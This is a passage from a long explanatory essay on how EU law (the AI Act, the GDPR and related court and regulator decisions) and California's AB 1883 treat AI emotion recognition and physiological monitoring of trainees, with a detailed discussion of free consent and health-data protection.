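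Systems that adjust an exercise to the trainee's inferred state are a harder case. With the Dutch flight trainer, a wrong label could mean a pilot gets less practice, which could affect later results even if no examiner saw the label. The Commission doesn't address such indirect effects. On a strict reading of "cannot", a school could use inferred emotions to adjust practice only if it made sure every trainee still covered the material in the exam.

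The permission for schools is also narrower than the one for employers, because it mentions role-play. A simulated cardiac arrest probably qualifies, since students act as the nurses in charge and treat a pretend patient, but a student practising stitches alone at a bench is not playing a role in any ordinary sense. The call-centre example has no such limit, so a hospital might be allowed to give an employed resident private feedback on stitching while a medical school could not give it to a student. The Commission doesn't explain the difference and may not have intended it.

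A more basic weakness is that Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training. It allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission says should be interpreted narrowly. A court could decide that the permission has no basis in the Act. A training provider could reasonably argue that legislators were worried about powerful institutions treating people badly because of an inferred emotion, and that this danger is much smaller when the result can't reach anyone with power over the trainee. But the provider would still be relying on guidance rather than the text of the law.

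### Medical reasons, safety and fatigue

A nursing school might argue that it scores composure for safety reasons, to protect patients. According to the Commission, the exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. The use must also be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and backed by safeguards such as a written expert opinion. Necessity depends on the danger itself, not on what the employer or school says it needs, and the provider must consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. An obvious alternative to scoring composure is to run a harder simulation and mark trainees on the treatment they give.

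The exception doesn't allow scoring, even if it allows the measurement. The Commission accepts that an employer may monitor stress or lack of concentration when a lapse would be dangerous, for instance among people working with hazardous machines or chemicals, but the employer may not use the data to assess anyone's performance. A school's best argument is that keeping unsafe nurses away from patients is the safety purpose, so the mark is not a second use. The Commission's other examples count against this argument, because the banned uses include emotion recognition in recruitment and admissions tests, where a hospital or flight school could argue the same thing.

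The medical exception leaves even less room for scoring trainees. For therapeutic uses, the Commission requires medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. It excludes general monitoring of stress or well-being, as well as systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in education. It accepts tools that help autistic students or employees and tools that improve access for blind or deaf people. A headset could therefore be legal if it helps an autistic trainee understand a patient's expression, but not if it rates the trainee's own warmth.

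Fatigue needs no exception because the Act does not count it as an emotion. Recital 18 classes pain and fatigue as physical states, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. But slower breathing and greater heart rate variability, the changes that Bosch and colleagues saw in train drivers, might also appear in a bored trainee. A company could sell the same model as a fatigue detector, which would be legal, or as a boredom detector, which would be illegal in a classroom. The data would be identical, so an authority would have to look at how the company trained and advertised the model, and at how the school used its output.

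The exclusion would apparently also allow a flight school to mark cadets down for tiredness without breaking Article 5(1)(f), because fatigue is a physical state however the reading is used. The school would still have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, because these cover AI that evaluates learning outcomes.

### Soldiers and research participants

Article 2 excludes AI systems from the Act when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it applies to a private contractor running an army simulator as well as to the army. The ban would not protect the air force pilots who flew the Dutch trainer if their service adopted it purely for military training. If the manufacturer sold the same product to an airline, the ban would apply to the airline.

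Whether the exclusion covers a system with both military and civilian uses depends on the word "exclusively". For example, an army medical school may train recruits for the battlefield and also award a nursing qualification that civilian hospitals recognise. A system that scored students for that qualification would also serve a civilian purpose, so the exclusion might not cover it. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover a police academy's system, because ordinary policing is neither defence nor national security.

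The Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university can therefore study whether EEG predicts nursing skill, although it still needs ethical approval and a lawful basis for using the data. It can't rely on the exclusion once the predictions affect participants' marks, because research is then no longer the only purpose.

### What the law requires of systems outside the ban

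Emotion recognition systems that escape the ban, including the permitted training tools, are still high-risk under the Act. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, check the quality of the data used to develop them, document how they work, and design them so that people can oversee them. Organizations deploying a system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, and keep its logs. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing one.

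Most of these duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that list includes systems in biometrics, employment and education. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

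If a system, such as a feedback headband, is put on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if somebody significantly changes its design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some state universities and hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private flight school could in principle keep using an old, unchanged system indefinitely. The ban itself, however, applies to both old and new systems.

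Article 50(3) imposes one duty that already applies: anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives a general start date of 2 August 2026 in its summary and lists no exception there for Article 50. A school that uses a permitted feedback headband must therefore tell its students that the device infers their emotions.

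Under Article 99 of the Act, the maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a state nursing school may face a smaller fine than the company that supplied the system.

Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the list of banned practices completed in May 2026, notes that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that governments had not yet named all the responsible authorities. Some of those consulted wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to areas such as migration, but the Commission saw no immediate need.

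A 2022 Hungarian case, decided under the GDPR before the AI Act existed, gives some idea of how a regulator might reason. Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

### California's AB 1883

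California's governor approved AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, as Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI tools on employees if the tools recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state or collect neural data. The text sets no start date. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), most California bills take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, unless they are urgent or set another date, so the ban probably starts on 1 January 2027.

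The definition of an employer is broad and expressly includes the University of California, community college districts and other public bodies. The definition of a tool is also broad, covering almost any means of collecting data about employees except direct observation by a person. A wristband in a hospital simulation would qualify if its software used AI.

California's AB 1883 has no exception for training, and it prohibits the inference itself, whoever sees the result. A hospital that showed a resident a private stress score and then deleted it would break the law unless another exception applied, while the European Commission would allow the same practice in the EU. But AB 1883 protects only people who already work for the employer, so an airline in California could apparently use emotion recognition to choose between applicants, which the Commission treats as illegal in the EU.

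The safety clause is the most uncertain part, because it allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety" without saying whether that tool may infer emotions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), which analyzes the bill as of April 2026, describes an earlier safety clause that excluded AI tools that inferred emotions or collected neural data. Legislators later removed that condition. An employer can argue that legislators meant to allow emotion inference for safety. An employee can reply that a broad reading would let almost any hospital or airline escape the ban, since safety is part of everything they do. The employer's reading seems to fit the final wording better, because a safety clause would add little if it covered only tools the law already allowed.

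AB 1883 also lacks the EU's rule against reusing safety data. If a court accepted that a hospital could monitor surgeons' stress to protect patients, the law would not expressly stop the hospital from consulting the same readings at a promotion review. The hospital's better defence would be to show that it originally collected the readings for safety, but an authority might doubt this if the hospital had planned the promotion review first.

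The exemption for defence and aircraft covers only the development of aircraft for the national airspace and of products or services for military, space, defence or national security purposes. The tool must also be reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. A manufacturer testing a new cockpit under a federal contract might qualify, but an airline teaching cadets to fly an existing aircraft would not, because it isn't developing anything.

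An employer who breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $500 per violation, but the text doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a hospital that scored 20 residents in 10 sessions each, the maximum would be $10,000 if each resident counted as one violation and $100,000 if each session did. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for punitive damages and a court order to stop the practice. Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The final text still mentions an employee who "may recover" a penalty, but it doesn't specify a procedure.

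### Are skin conductance and EMG neural data?

AB 1883 defines neural data as information that is generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, so EEG clearly counts. The peripheral nervous system is the nerves outside them, including those that control muscles and sweat glands. Whether the other two signals count depends on how directly a sensor has to measure those nerves.

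Skin conductance is probably not neural data. The electrodes measure the skin, and heat can change the reading too. Any conclusion about the nerves is inferred from information about sweat, and the definition seems to exclude that kind of inference. An employee could still argue that researchers use skin conductance precisely because it follows the activity of the nerves that drive sweating.

It is less clear whether EMG counts as neural data. A signal from a motor nerve triggers electrical activity in the muscle fibres it supplies, which the electrodes record almost immediately after the nerve fires. With many electrodes, researchers can even work out when individual nerve cells fired. But the electricity they record comes from muscle. If every effect of a nerve counted as neural data, keystrokes would too, and legislators can hardly have meant that. A court could decide either way, and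 it might treat a dense array of electrodes differently from a single pair on the cheek.

The type of data often won't matter, because the ban on inferring emotions applies to all of it. It becomes decisive when a tool infers something other than emotions. Suppose a hospital uses AI to estimate residents' workload, and a court decides that workload is not an emotional state. An EEG headband would still be illegal because it collects neural data. A wristband that estimated workload from sweat would probably be legal, even if its estimates were less accurate.

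The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is a US precedent for restricting what employers may conclude from an employee's body. It bars most private employers from requiring, or even requesting, that staff or applicants take a lie-detector test. The ban on requests suggests that Congress doubted how freely employees could refuse. A polygraph records skin conductance, breathing and signs of heart activity. The Act applies when someone uses such signals to judge honesty, so it could cover a private hospital that treated a jump in a resident's skin conductance as proof of lying about a drug label. It would not cover a hospital that deducted points for poor composure, and it exempts government employers, including the army.

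### Four trainees under both laws

The table assumes that the system uses AI and infers an emotion from physiological data.

| Trainee | EU, if the result affects a mark | EU, if it is only feedback | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing student | Illegal | Probably legal in a role-play, if it cannot affect marks or certification | Not covered, unless the student is also an employee |
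| Employed medical resident | Illegal | Probably legal, if it cannot affect assessment, promotion or the job | Illegal even as feedback, unless the safety clause applies |
| Airline cadet | Illegal | Probably legal, on the student's or the employee's conditions | Illegal if the airline employs the cadet, with the same safety clause; not covered if the cadet is a paying student |
| Army recruit | Not covered, if the use is exclusively military | Not covered, if the use is exclusively military | Not covered |

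In California, the nursing student's legal position could change during her course. Under AB 1883, to employ means to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a student on a hospital placement could argue that the hospital employs her by permitting her to work there. The argument is weaker for a simulation on campus, where nobody needs the work she does.

In Los Angeles, whether a cadet is protected can depend on who pays for the training. A cadet on an airline's payroll would be protected, but one paying fees to fly the same simulator would not. In the EU, both would be protected, because the ban covers flight schools and airlines.

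Military recruits have almost no protection under these laws. US states can't regulate how the federal government trains its soldiers, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover exclusively military use. Recruits also have less freedom than most trainees to refuse a sensor or to leave, so if unequal power is a good reason for the EU ban, it applies more strongly to them than to students. The better justification for excluding them is the constitutional one that EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, but this doesn't show that scoring recruits is fair.

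### Does the EU ban block useful teaching?

Some researchers and companies think the EU went too far. *Ethics in Affective Computing*, a blog post by Blueskeye, a company that sells emotion recognition based on faces and voices, calls the "outright ban" in education a shame. The post describes systems that detect boredom or frustration so that a teacher or program can adapt the lesson, and argues that such work could do good ethically and safely. Blueskeye has a commercial interest in the question and mentions its own product in the post, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

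For simulation training, the Commission's permission addresses much of the objection. A nursing school may let students see how their arousal changed during a simulated emergency, provided the result can't affect their marks. It may also take part in research. It may not grade students on inferred emotions, but the evidence so far gives it little reason to do so.

The permission is much less useful for the systems the post describes. Software that detects boredom in an ordinary maths lesson is not part of a role-play, and the Commission expressly rejects inferring students' interest and attention. If such software improved learning without affecting anyone's marks, the ban would deny students a real benefit, though its size remains unclear. The Dutch flight trainer brought no clear benefit, but one small experiment on pilots' workload can't show what would help schoolchildren. The research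 exclusion at least lets universities test this, and a clear benefit in a fair trial would be a good reason to widen the permission.

The objection is stronger against California's law, which has no exception for training. A hospital there that wants to give residents private feedback on their stress can either rely on the safety clause, without knowing whether a court would agree, or show them a plain, non-AI heart-rate trace and let them interpret it themselves.

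## Can a trainee freely consent to being monitored?

Before the simulated cardiac arrest, the nursing student would probably get a consent form for the wristband and headband. In the EU, signing it would not make it legal to use the data to mark the student's composure, because the ban on inferring emotions has no exception for consent. Consent still matters because schools and researchers also ask for it for private feedback and experiments, and because some trainees live in places that have no such ban. How meaningful that consent is depends on what the student understood and what would have happened if they had refused.

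### Four conditions, tested on a training course

Consent is usually thought to require information, understanding, voluntariness and the ability to withdraw. The GDPR similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For sensitive categories of data, such as health data, it must also be explicit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains these terms in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

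Under the guidelines, consent is informed only if people know at least who is responsible for the data, what each use is for, what type of data it involves, and that they can withdraw. Where relevant, they must also know about automated decisions and risky transfers of data abroad. A nursing school could give trainees all of this information on one page.

The consent page can't describe inferences that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the school records the student's EEG to estimate workload and keeps the raw file. Three years later, a company offers a model that it says can detect signs of depression in such files. The school could then learn something new about the student without taking another measurement, and the student could not have considered that when signing. The guidelines call a gradual widening of purposes "function creep" and require fresh consent for a new purpose unless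 the school has another lawful basis. A simpler protection is to delete the raw signal and keep only the workload estimate, which would leave later models much less data to analyze.

**Understanding.** A student can read a whole consent form and still misunderstand it. "The system is 80% accurate" sounds reassuring, but if few students are overwhelmed, most of those it flags as overwhelmed may not be. A student who doesn't know the technical meaning of "arousal" may not realize that it refers to alertness. The school could check understanding by asking the student to explain what a composure score of 41 would mean, how often such scores are wrong and who would see it.

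Voluntariness is the hardest condition of consent to meet on a training course, because the person asking often controls the certificate. An instructor may not intend to punish a refusal, but the student can't be sure of that. The instructor may later mark an exam, write a reference or recommend someone for a scarce placement, all of which depend partly on personal judgement. A student who has already paid two years of fees also can't easily leave the course.

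Refusing can also suggest that a student is anxious. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 expect to look anxious on the sensors. Half of them refuse, as do 10% of the other 80, so 10 of the 18 refusals come from anxious students. An instructor who knows who refused could guess that each of them has a 56% chance of being anxious, compared with 20% for the whole class. An anxious student who foresees this may agree to the sensor to avoid standing out. A promise not to penalise refusal therefore isn't enough, and the school also has to keep anyone who will mark the students from learning who refused.

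The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary of the rules, says that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A trainee can easily pull off a headband, but doing so halfway through a resuscitation exercise interrupts it in front of everyone. Withdrawing afterwards is less awkward but may be too late. The school can delete the recording, but an instructor who has seen the score may still remember it. If a developer has already trained a model on the recording, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned.

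Trainees must also be able to withdraw consent without penalty. In one EDPB example, an app works less well after a user withdraws consent to unnecessary motion tracking, and the EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid. In another, a shopper who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts but still gets general ones, which the EDPB considers acceptable. By analogy, a trainee who withdraws may lose the graph of their own skin conductance, which can't be drawn without the data, but should still get a full debriefing from the instructor.

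### One signature for several decisions

A student might be happy to wear a wristband but unwilling to let anyone infer fear from its data. Another might want to see the inference but keep it from an instructor. If the consent form has a single box, both students must accept or refuse everything. The form should instead separate four kinds of decision.

| Decision | What the nursing student might accept | What the student might refuse |
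|---|---|---|
| Wearing a sensor | A wristband | An EEG headband |
| Each inference | Arousal during each phase of the exercise | Fear, attention or deception |
| Each use of the result | A private graph after the exercise | Display to the group, or any effect on a mark |
| Reuse of the recording | One named study of stress in teams | Training a commercial model, or public release |

EU law requires some of this separation, but perhaps not all of it. The EDPB wants a separate choice for each purpose, but allows one consent to cover several operations that serve the same purpose. A school could argue that one consent is enough for inferring both arousal and fear, because both inferences serve the student's learning. The student has a good reason to want separate choices, because inferring fear reveals more and is much less reliable.

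The opposite danger is a form so detailed that nobody reads it. Asking separately about each combination of three sensors, four inferences and three uses would take 36 questions. The school can avoid most of these by collecting less, for example by recording only skin conductance, inferring only arousal and showing the result only to the student.

*Control of Physiological Signals Under Stress Using Biofeedback*, by Scott, Chaudhary and Bagade, gives an example of an itemised consent form. Participants learned to control their breathing and heart rate, then used the technique in a frightening virtual reality game. The form's seven items included a warning that the game was as stressful as a horror film for people aged 15 and over, and separate items on storage for future research and sharing anonymised data in a public repository. Participants could take part without agreeing to public sharing.

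None of the seven items mentions mental states, although Scott and colleagues themselves say researchers should explain that such data will represent a participant's mental and emotional states, and should protect them like other sensitive psychological reports. The separate information sheet may have covered this, but the point is important enough to have its own box. They also warn that EEG can identify a person, so a promise to anonymise it before sharing is harder to keep than a promise to remove names. If anonymisation does work, the researchers can no longer find one participant's recording to delete it.

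### How EU law treats unequal power

Recital 43 of the GDPR says consent should not be a valid legal ground where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, particularly a public authority. The EDPB applies this to employers too, and considers employees' consent unlikely to be free because they may fear the consequences of refusing. It accepts their consent only in exceptional cases where neither consenting nor refusing has any adverse consequences, such as when a film crew works in an office and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. The EDPB also says a public school may ask students for permission to print their photographs in a student magazine, as long as those who refuse lose nothing.

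An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested face recognition for taking attendance. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 students as they entered a classroom, and software compared the images with photographs registered in advance. The local school board said that roll calls took ten minutes a lesson and that the technology could save the school 17,280 hours a year. Guardians gave explicit approval. Students could choose an ordinary roll call instead, and those who took part could withdraw at any time.

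The Swedish authority, Datainspektionen, still rejected the consent. It reasoned in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) that students depend on their school for grades, study grants and education, and so for their chances of later work or study. It accepted that consent might work for school photographs, but not for attendance, which the school had a legal duty to check and which mattered a great deal to the student. The authority also found that the school had collected more data than it needed and had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. It fined the board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, and warned it against continuing. IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) reports that this was the authority's first fine under the GDPR. In 2021 a Stockholm appeal court rejected the board's appeal and agreed that the consent was not voluntary,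 according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

**Bocconi, 2021.** During the pandemic, Bocconi University in Milan used software from the company Respondus to supervise exams that students took at home. One module stopped students from opening other programs. The other analysed the student's face to check that the same person stayed at the screen, recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, and sent the professor a report flagging anything unusual. After a student complained, the university argued that it processed no biometric data, but Respondus told the Italian data protection authority that the software created a biometric template of each face.

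According to *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), published by the digital rights group EDRi, the authority held that the students' consent was neither free nor a suitable legal basis, because the university was awarding degrees with legal value and students were in a weaker position. It also classed the flags as profiling, and worried that monitoring could affect students emotionally and so indirectly affect their results. The same concern could apply to anyone who wears a headband during an exam.

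The authority fined Bocconi €200,000. It has since written that Italy's Court of Cassation in 2024 and the Milan court in 2025 confirmed its decision. But Constructor Tech, which sells exam monitoring, says in its guide *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* that the fine is now €150,000.

A later Italian case is closer to the nursing student's, because it involved people training for a profession. In 2024 the online university eCampus used face recognition to check who was attending a course for future teachers. Students who refused could not take the course or gain the qualification. The university argued that they were free to enrol with another provider that taught in person. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), the Italian authority rejected this argument, citing the EDPB's view that an organisation can't show that consent is free by pointing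 to another organisation's service. It also held that even a private university performs a public task when it runs a legally recognised qualifying course, and that it needs a basis in law for such processing and can't rely on students' consent. It fined the university €50,000.

These three cases concerned identity or attendance rather than emotions, so they don't settle how a court would treat a wristband. But their reasoning about dependence easily applies here. A school that grades composure has at least as much power over a student as one that takes attendance, and the grade matters more. A nursing school also can't set aside the Swedish case because its own students are adults. The Swedish authority did mention that pupils are often children, but the Italian authority reached the same conclusion about university students at Bocconi and eCampus.

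### Trainees as research participants

Most monitoring of this kind happens in research, where participants usually sign a consent form and an ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) checks the plan first. The committee can ask whether a study is stressful enough to do harm, whether the data are secure, and who will approach participants. In the virtual-reality study that Scott and colleagues describe, a pilot group first rated the frightening scenes on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used only those rated 7 or below.

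Approval from a committee doesn't establish that a project complies with data protection law. The EDPB distinguishes consent as an ethical safeguard from consent as the legal basis for using personal data. A university might process the data on another legal basis and still have to ask participants whether they want to take part. Pilot projects must also comply, because the GDPR has no exemption for trials, as the Swedish authority pointed out.

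**Students recruited by their own teachers.** A lecturer who studies stress in simulation can easily recruit participants from their own class. Students may agree to please the lecturer, or because they think refusal will look uncooperative. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, requires somebody independent to seek consent when a participant depends on the researcher. In a nursing course, a colleague with no part in teaching or marking should therefore recruit the students, and the lecturer should not learn who took part until the marks are final. If participants earn course credit, the school should offer the same credit for another task of similar length, so that students are not penalised for refusing.

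If the simulation is compulsory, it is even less clear to students that they can choose whether to join the study. They should be able to do the simulation without joining, and the information sheet should make clear which parts belong to the course and which to the research.

A recruit may hear a commander's request as an order, however politely it is phrased. Group briefings add pressure from other recruits, who can see who stays behind to sign. The US Department of Defense forbids superiors to influence their subordinates' decisions about joining a study, or to be present when researchers recruit those subordinates. These rules are sensible, but they cover only the decision to join. If a commander can later obtain the readings, a recruit who freely joined a fatigue study may find that the results affect a posting. Researchers should therefore agree in writing, before anyone signs, that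 no individual results will reach the chain of command.

**Incidental health findings.** A sensor may pick up something the researchers were not looking for, such as an irregular pulse or an EEG pattern resembling those seen in epilepsy. Research devices are not diagnostic, so some of these findings will be false alarms. Even a false alarm can disrupt training. A cadet pilot who hears about a possible heart problem may have to report it to an aviation doctor and stop flying while specialists investigate.

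Researchers need to plan how they will respond to signs of a medical problem before they find any. The consent form should say whether anyone qualified will check the recordings for medical problems, since participants may otherwise assume that hearing nothing means they are healthy. It should ask whether participants want to be told about a possible problem, and name any urgent dangers that researchers would tell them about regardless. It should also promise that researchers will report findings to the participant and not to the school, airline or regiment.

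**Future studies and withdrawal.** The virtual-reality team planned to keep its dataset for ten years, and researchers often can't say exactly what they will do with data that far ahead. Recital 33 of the GDPR therefore lets people consent to certain areas of research instead of a single project. "Stress in clinical teams" might be specific enough as an area, but "improving artificial intelligence" would not be. The EDPB reads the recital narrowly for special category data and prefers that researchers ask again as each new stage becomes clear. It also sees no research exemption from withdrawal, so if a participant withdraws, the researchers must in principle delete the personal data straight away.

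### Can consent work if refusal costs nothing?

Some would argue that if unequal power made consent worthless, adults could not consent to employment either. They might add that dismissing every trainee's consent is also disrespectful, and that a student who is curious about how their body reacts under pressure should not need protection from a graph that only they can see. On this view, schools should keep asking for consent and let trainees refuse without penalty.

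The EDPB's guidelines partly support this, since they allow consent when the same organisation offers a genuinely equivalent service without the extra data use. But the Skellefteå case is a serious obstacle, because the authority found the relationship too unequal even though students who refused seem to have lost only the time it took to answer a roll call. The authority's contrast with school photographs suggests that consent is more likely to be valid for activities that are optional and have little bearing on a student's record. Trainees could perhaps consent to monitoring for feedback after a practice session, but almost certainly not to monitoring in a graded exam.

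Using sensors to score students also raises a problem that a consent form can't solve. If an assessment without sensors is good enough to certify a nurse, the school doesn't need sensors for certification. Otherwise, students who refuse monitoring get an inferior assessment. Consent therefore works best where monitoring isn't needed for the certificate.

The following procedure would give the nursing student a real choice about feedback:

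1. At least a week before the simulation, a coordinator who neither teaches nor marks the student explains the wristband and headband. The student learns which states the software infers, how often it is wrong with new people, who sees the result and when the school deletes it.
2. The student explains the main points back to the coordinator, who corrects any misunderstanding before asking for a decision.
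3. The student answers separately about each sensor, each inference, private feedback, research and model training. Every box starts empty, and an empty box means no.
4. The coordinator keeps the answers. Teachers, examiners and placement officers can't see them.
5. The monitored simulation is a practice session, run by an instructor who will not mark the student. Anyone who refuses does the same simulated cardiac arrest, for the same length of time, with an equally long debriefing.
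6. Every student then takes the graded assessment without sensors. Examiners use one checklist of actions, such as starting compressions promptly and giving the right drug, and everyone who passes receives the same certificate.
7. The student can withdraw on the same web page used to consent, without giving a reason. The coordinator then deletes the recording and everything inferred from it. If the student agreed to model training, the page shows the date after which the developer can no longer remove the recording's influence.
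8. The school asks again before any new inference or use, and treats no reply as a refusal.

The separate practice session in step 5 matters because if some students wore headbands during the graded assessment, the examiners could see who had refused, even if the coordinator kept the refusals secret.

If a school outside the EU insisted on recording during the graded assessment, it would have to offer an unmonitored version with the same scenario, time limit, checklist and weight in the final mark, and use examiners who had not taught the student. It could test whether the two versions are equivalent by randomly assigning students who are willing to take either. Comparing students who agreed with those who refused would be misleading, because anxious students may be more likely to refuse. If the monitored group scored lower, the headband might be distracting people. If it scored higher, the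 students who refused would have a fair complaint.

The school should also check whether students feel free to refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 students say in an anonymous survey that they would rather not wear the headband, but only 2 refuse. At least 18 reluctant students have agreed anyway, and the school should find out what they were afraid of.

Even this procedure might fail in Italy, where the authority holds that universities perform a public task, which leaves little room for consent in anything connected to a qualification. Other legal grounds may be available there. The procedure would still be worth following, because the student's choice matters ethically even when consent is not the legal basis for processing the data.

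### Could a union or student body agree instead?

A union can make up for some of what a single trainee lacks. It can hire an expert to examine the error rates, refuse monitoring without exposing any particular member, and threaten consequences if the employer breaks a promise. If a hospital wanted to give its residents feedback on their stress, their union might persuade it to bar managers from seeing the data, which no resident could do alone. The union could also demand regular audits, which a single trainee probably wouldn't know to ask for.

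But collective agreement can't entirely replace individual consent. A union might accept headbands because 80% of its members don't mind them, while the other 20% include people with anxiety disorders, for whom the readings are more revealing. A majority can negotiate conditions for everyone, but it has no obvious authority to consent to the disclosure of one person's mental states. It would be better for the union to negotiate limits on monitoring that apply to everyone, and for each trainee to remain free to refuse even the monitoring those limits allow.

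The GDPR lets member states use collective agreements to set more specific rules on employees' data, but an agreement doesn't exempt an employer from the law. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the municipality of Bolzano €84,000 for monitoring employees' internet use, after an employee learned of the monitoring during disciplinary proceedings and complained. According to Studio Valter Franco's *Garante privacy* (2021), the authority held that monitoring must comply with labour and privacy law whatever the unions have agreed.

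Student representative bodies are usually in a weaker position. They may sit on university committees, but they rarely negotiate binding agreements, and students who strike mostly harm their own education. For their agreement to be meaningful, a university would have to give them a veto over new sensors and pay for independent advice. Military recruits have even less bargaining power in countries such as the United States, where federal law bars members of the armed forces from joining a union that would bargain over their conditions of service.

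## How must physiological data be protected?

A nursing school that obtained valid consent, or agreed limits with a union, would still have to protect the recording. Copies of the raw signal, the extracted features, the inferred state and the score of 41 may all be stored on the school's server, at the software company and in a backup. The GDPR applies to all of them, even when the AI Act allows the system because it only gives feedback.

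### What the GDPR calls each stage of the data

Data from all four stages are personal data as long as somebody can link them to the student. This includes the score, even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, even though they express an opinion.

It can be hard to say whether physiological data are health data, a special category that the GDPR prohibits processing unless an exception applies. The GDPR defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. Recital 35 includes information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever its source. Read literally, the recital covers every recording from a wristband. On a narrower reading, data showing that a student sweated during chest compressions would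 not be health data, because they reveal no more about the student's health than a flushed face does.

In 2015, the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, advised that raw sensor data are health data if someone could use them, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health or risk of illness. It also counted those conclusions as health data, whether or not they were accurate.

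The Court of Justice has since read the special categories broadly. In Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, it held that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive fact counts as processing special category data. The head of a publicly funded organisation had failed to file a declaration of private interests required by a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. An ethics commission would have published parts of the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not special category data, but readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

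Two later judgments extend this reasoning. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

Suppose the nursing student's skin conductance rises during the simulated arrest while their heart rate barely changes. A doctor seeing both traces might suspect that the student takes a beta-blocker, perhaps for a heart condition. The school never asked about medication, but under these judgments its recording could still count as health data.

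One objection is that almost anything then becomes health data, including a register of absences. The Court hasn't set a clear limit. The table gives a cautious reading for a training school.

| Stage | Is it health data? | Is it biometric data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Probably, since someone could search it for signs of illness or medication | Only if it can confirm who the student is |
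| Extracted features | Often, especially from long recordings or several sensors | Only if they can confirm who the student is |
| Inferred state | Yes for "signs of burnout"; debatable for "highly aroused for two minutes" | Usually not |
| Score | Debatable for a bare 41; more likely if the report presents it as a sign of anxiety | No |

Physiological data rarely count as special category data on the grounds that they are biometric. Under the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, and biometric data are special category data only when somebody processes them to identify someone uniquely. The school already knows from its register who wore the headband, so it doesn't need the brain signals to identify the student. If it used them to check that the right student was sitting a remote exam, they would be special category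 data.

### Which legal grounds are there besides consent?

A school needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR to process any personal data. For special category data, it also needs an exception under Article 9. Several grounds that look promising under one article have no counterpart in the other.

A **contract** is the simplest example. The processing must be necessary for the contract, and a private flight school would struggle to show that it needs the readings to deliver the course a cadet has paid for, because schools have trained pilots for a century without them. Article 9 also has no general exception for contracts.

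A private school could instead claim a **legitimate interest** in better teaching. It would have to show that the interest is real, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the trainees' rights don't outweigh it. The need is hard to show if asking pilots to rate their own workload would work nearly as well. Public authorities can't use this ground for their official tasks. Article 9 again has no matching exception.

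A state nursing school would more naturally rely on its **public task**. This needs a basis in law, and a statute requiring a school to train nurses doesn't obviously authorise it to record their brain activity. For health data, the school would also need a law that serves a substantial public interest, is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. A parliament could pass such a law, but would have to explain why observing students' behaviour is not enough.

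Employers have two further exceptions. They may process health data where employment law requires it, for example to meet a duty to keep workers safe. This might justify a fatigue alarm for a trainee operating heavy machinery, but would hardly justify grading a trainee's composure. They may also process health data to assess an employee's working capacity through occupational medicine. That exception requires a professional bound by secrecy, so it doesn't cover an instructor who views the readings on a dashboard. An occupational doctor would normally tell the employer whether someone is fit to work and keep the readings confidential.

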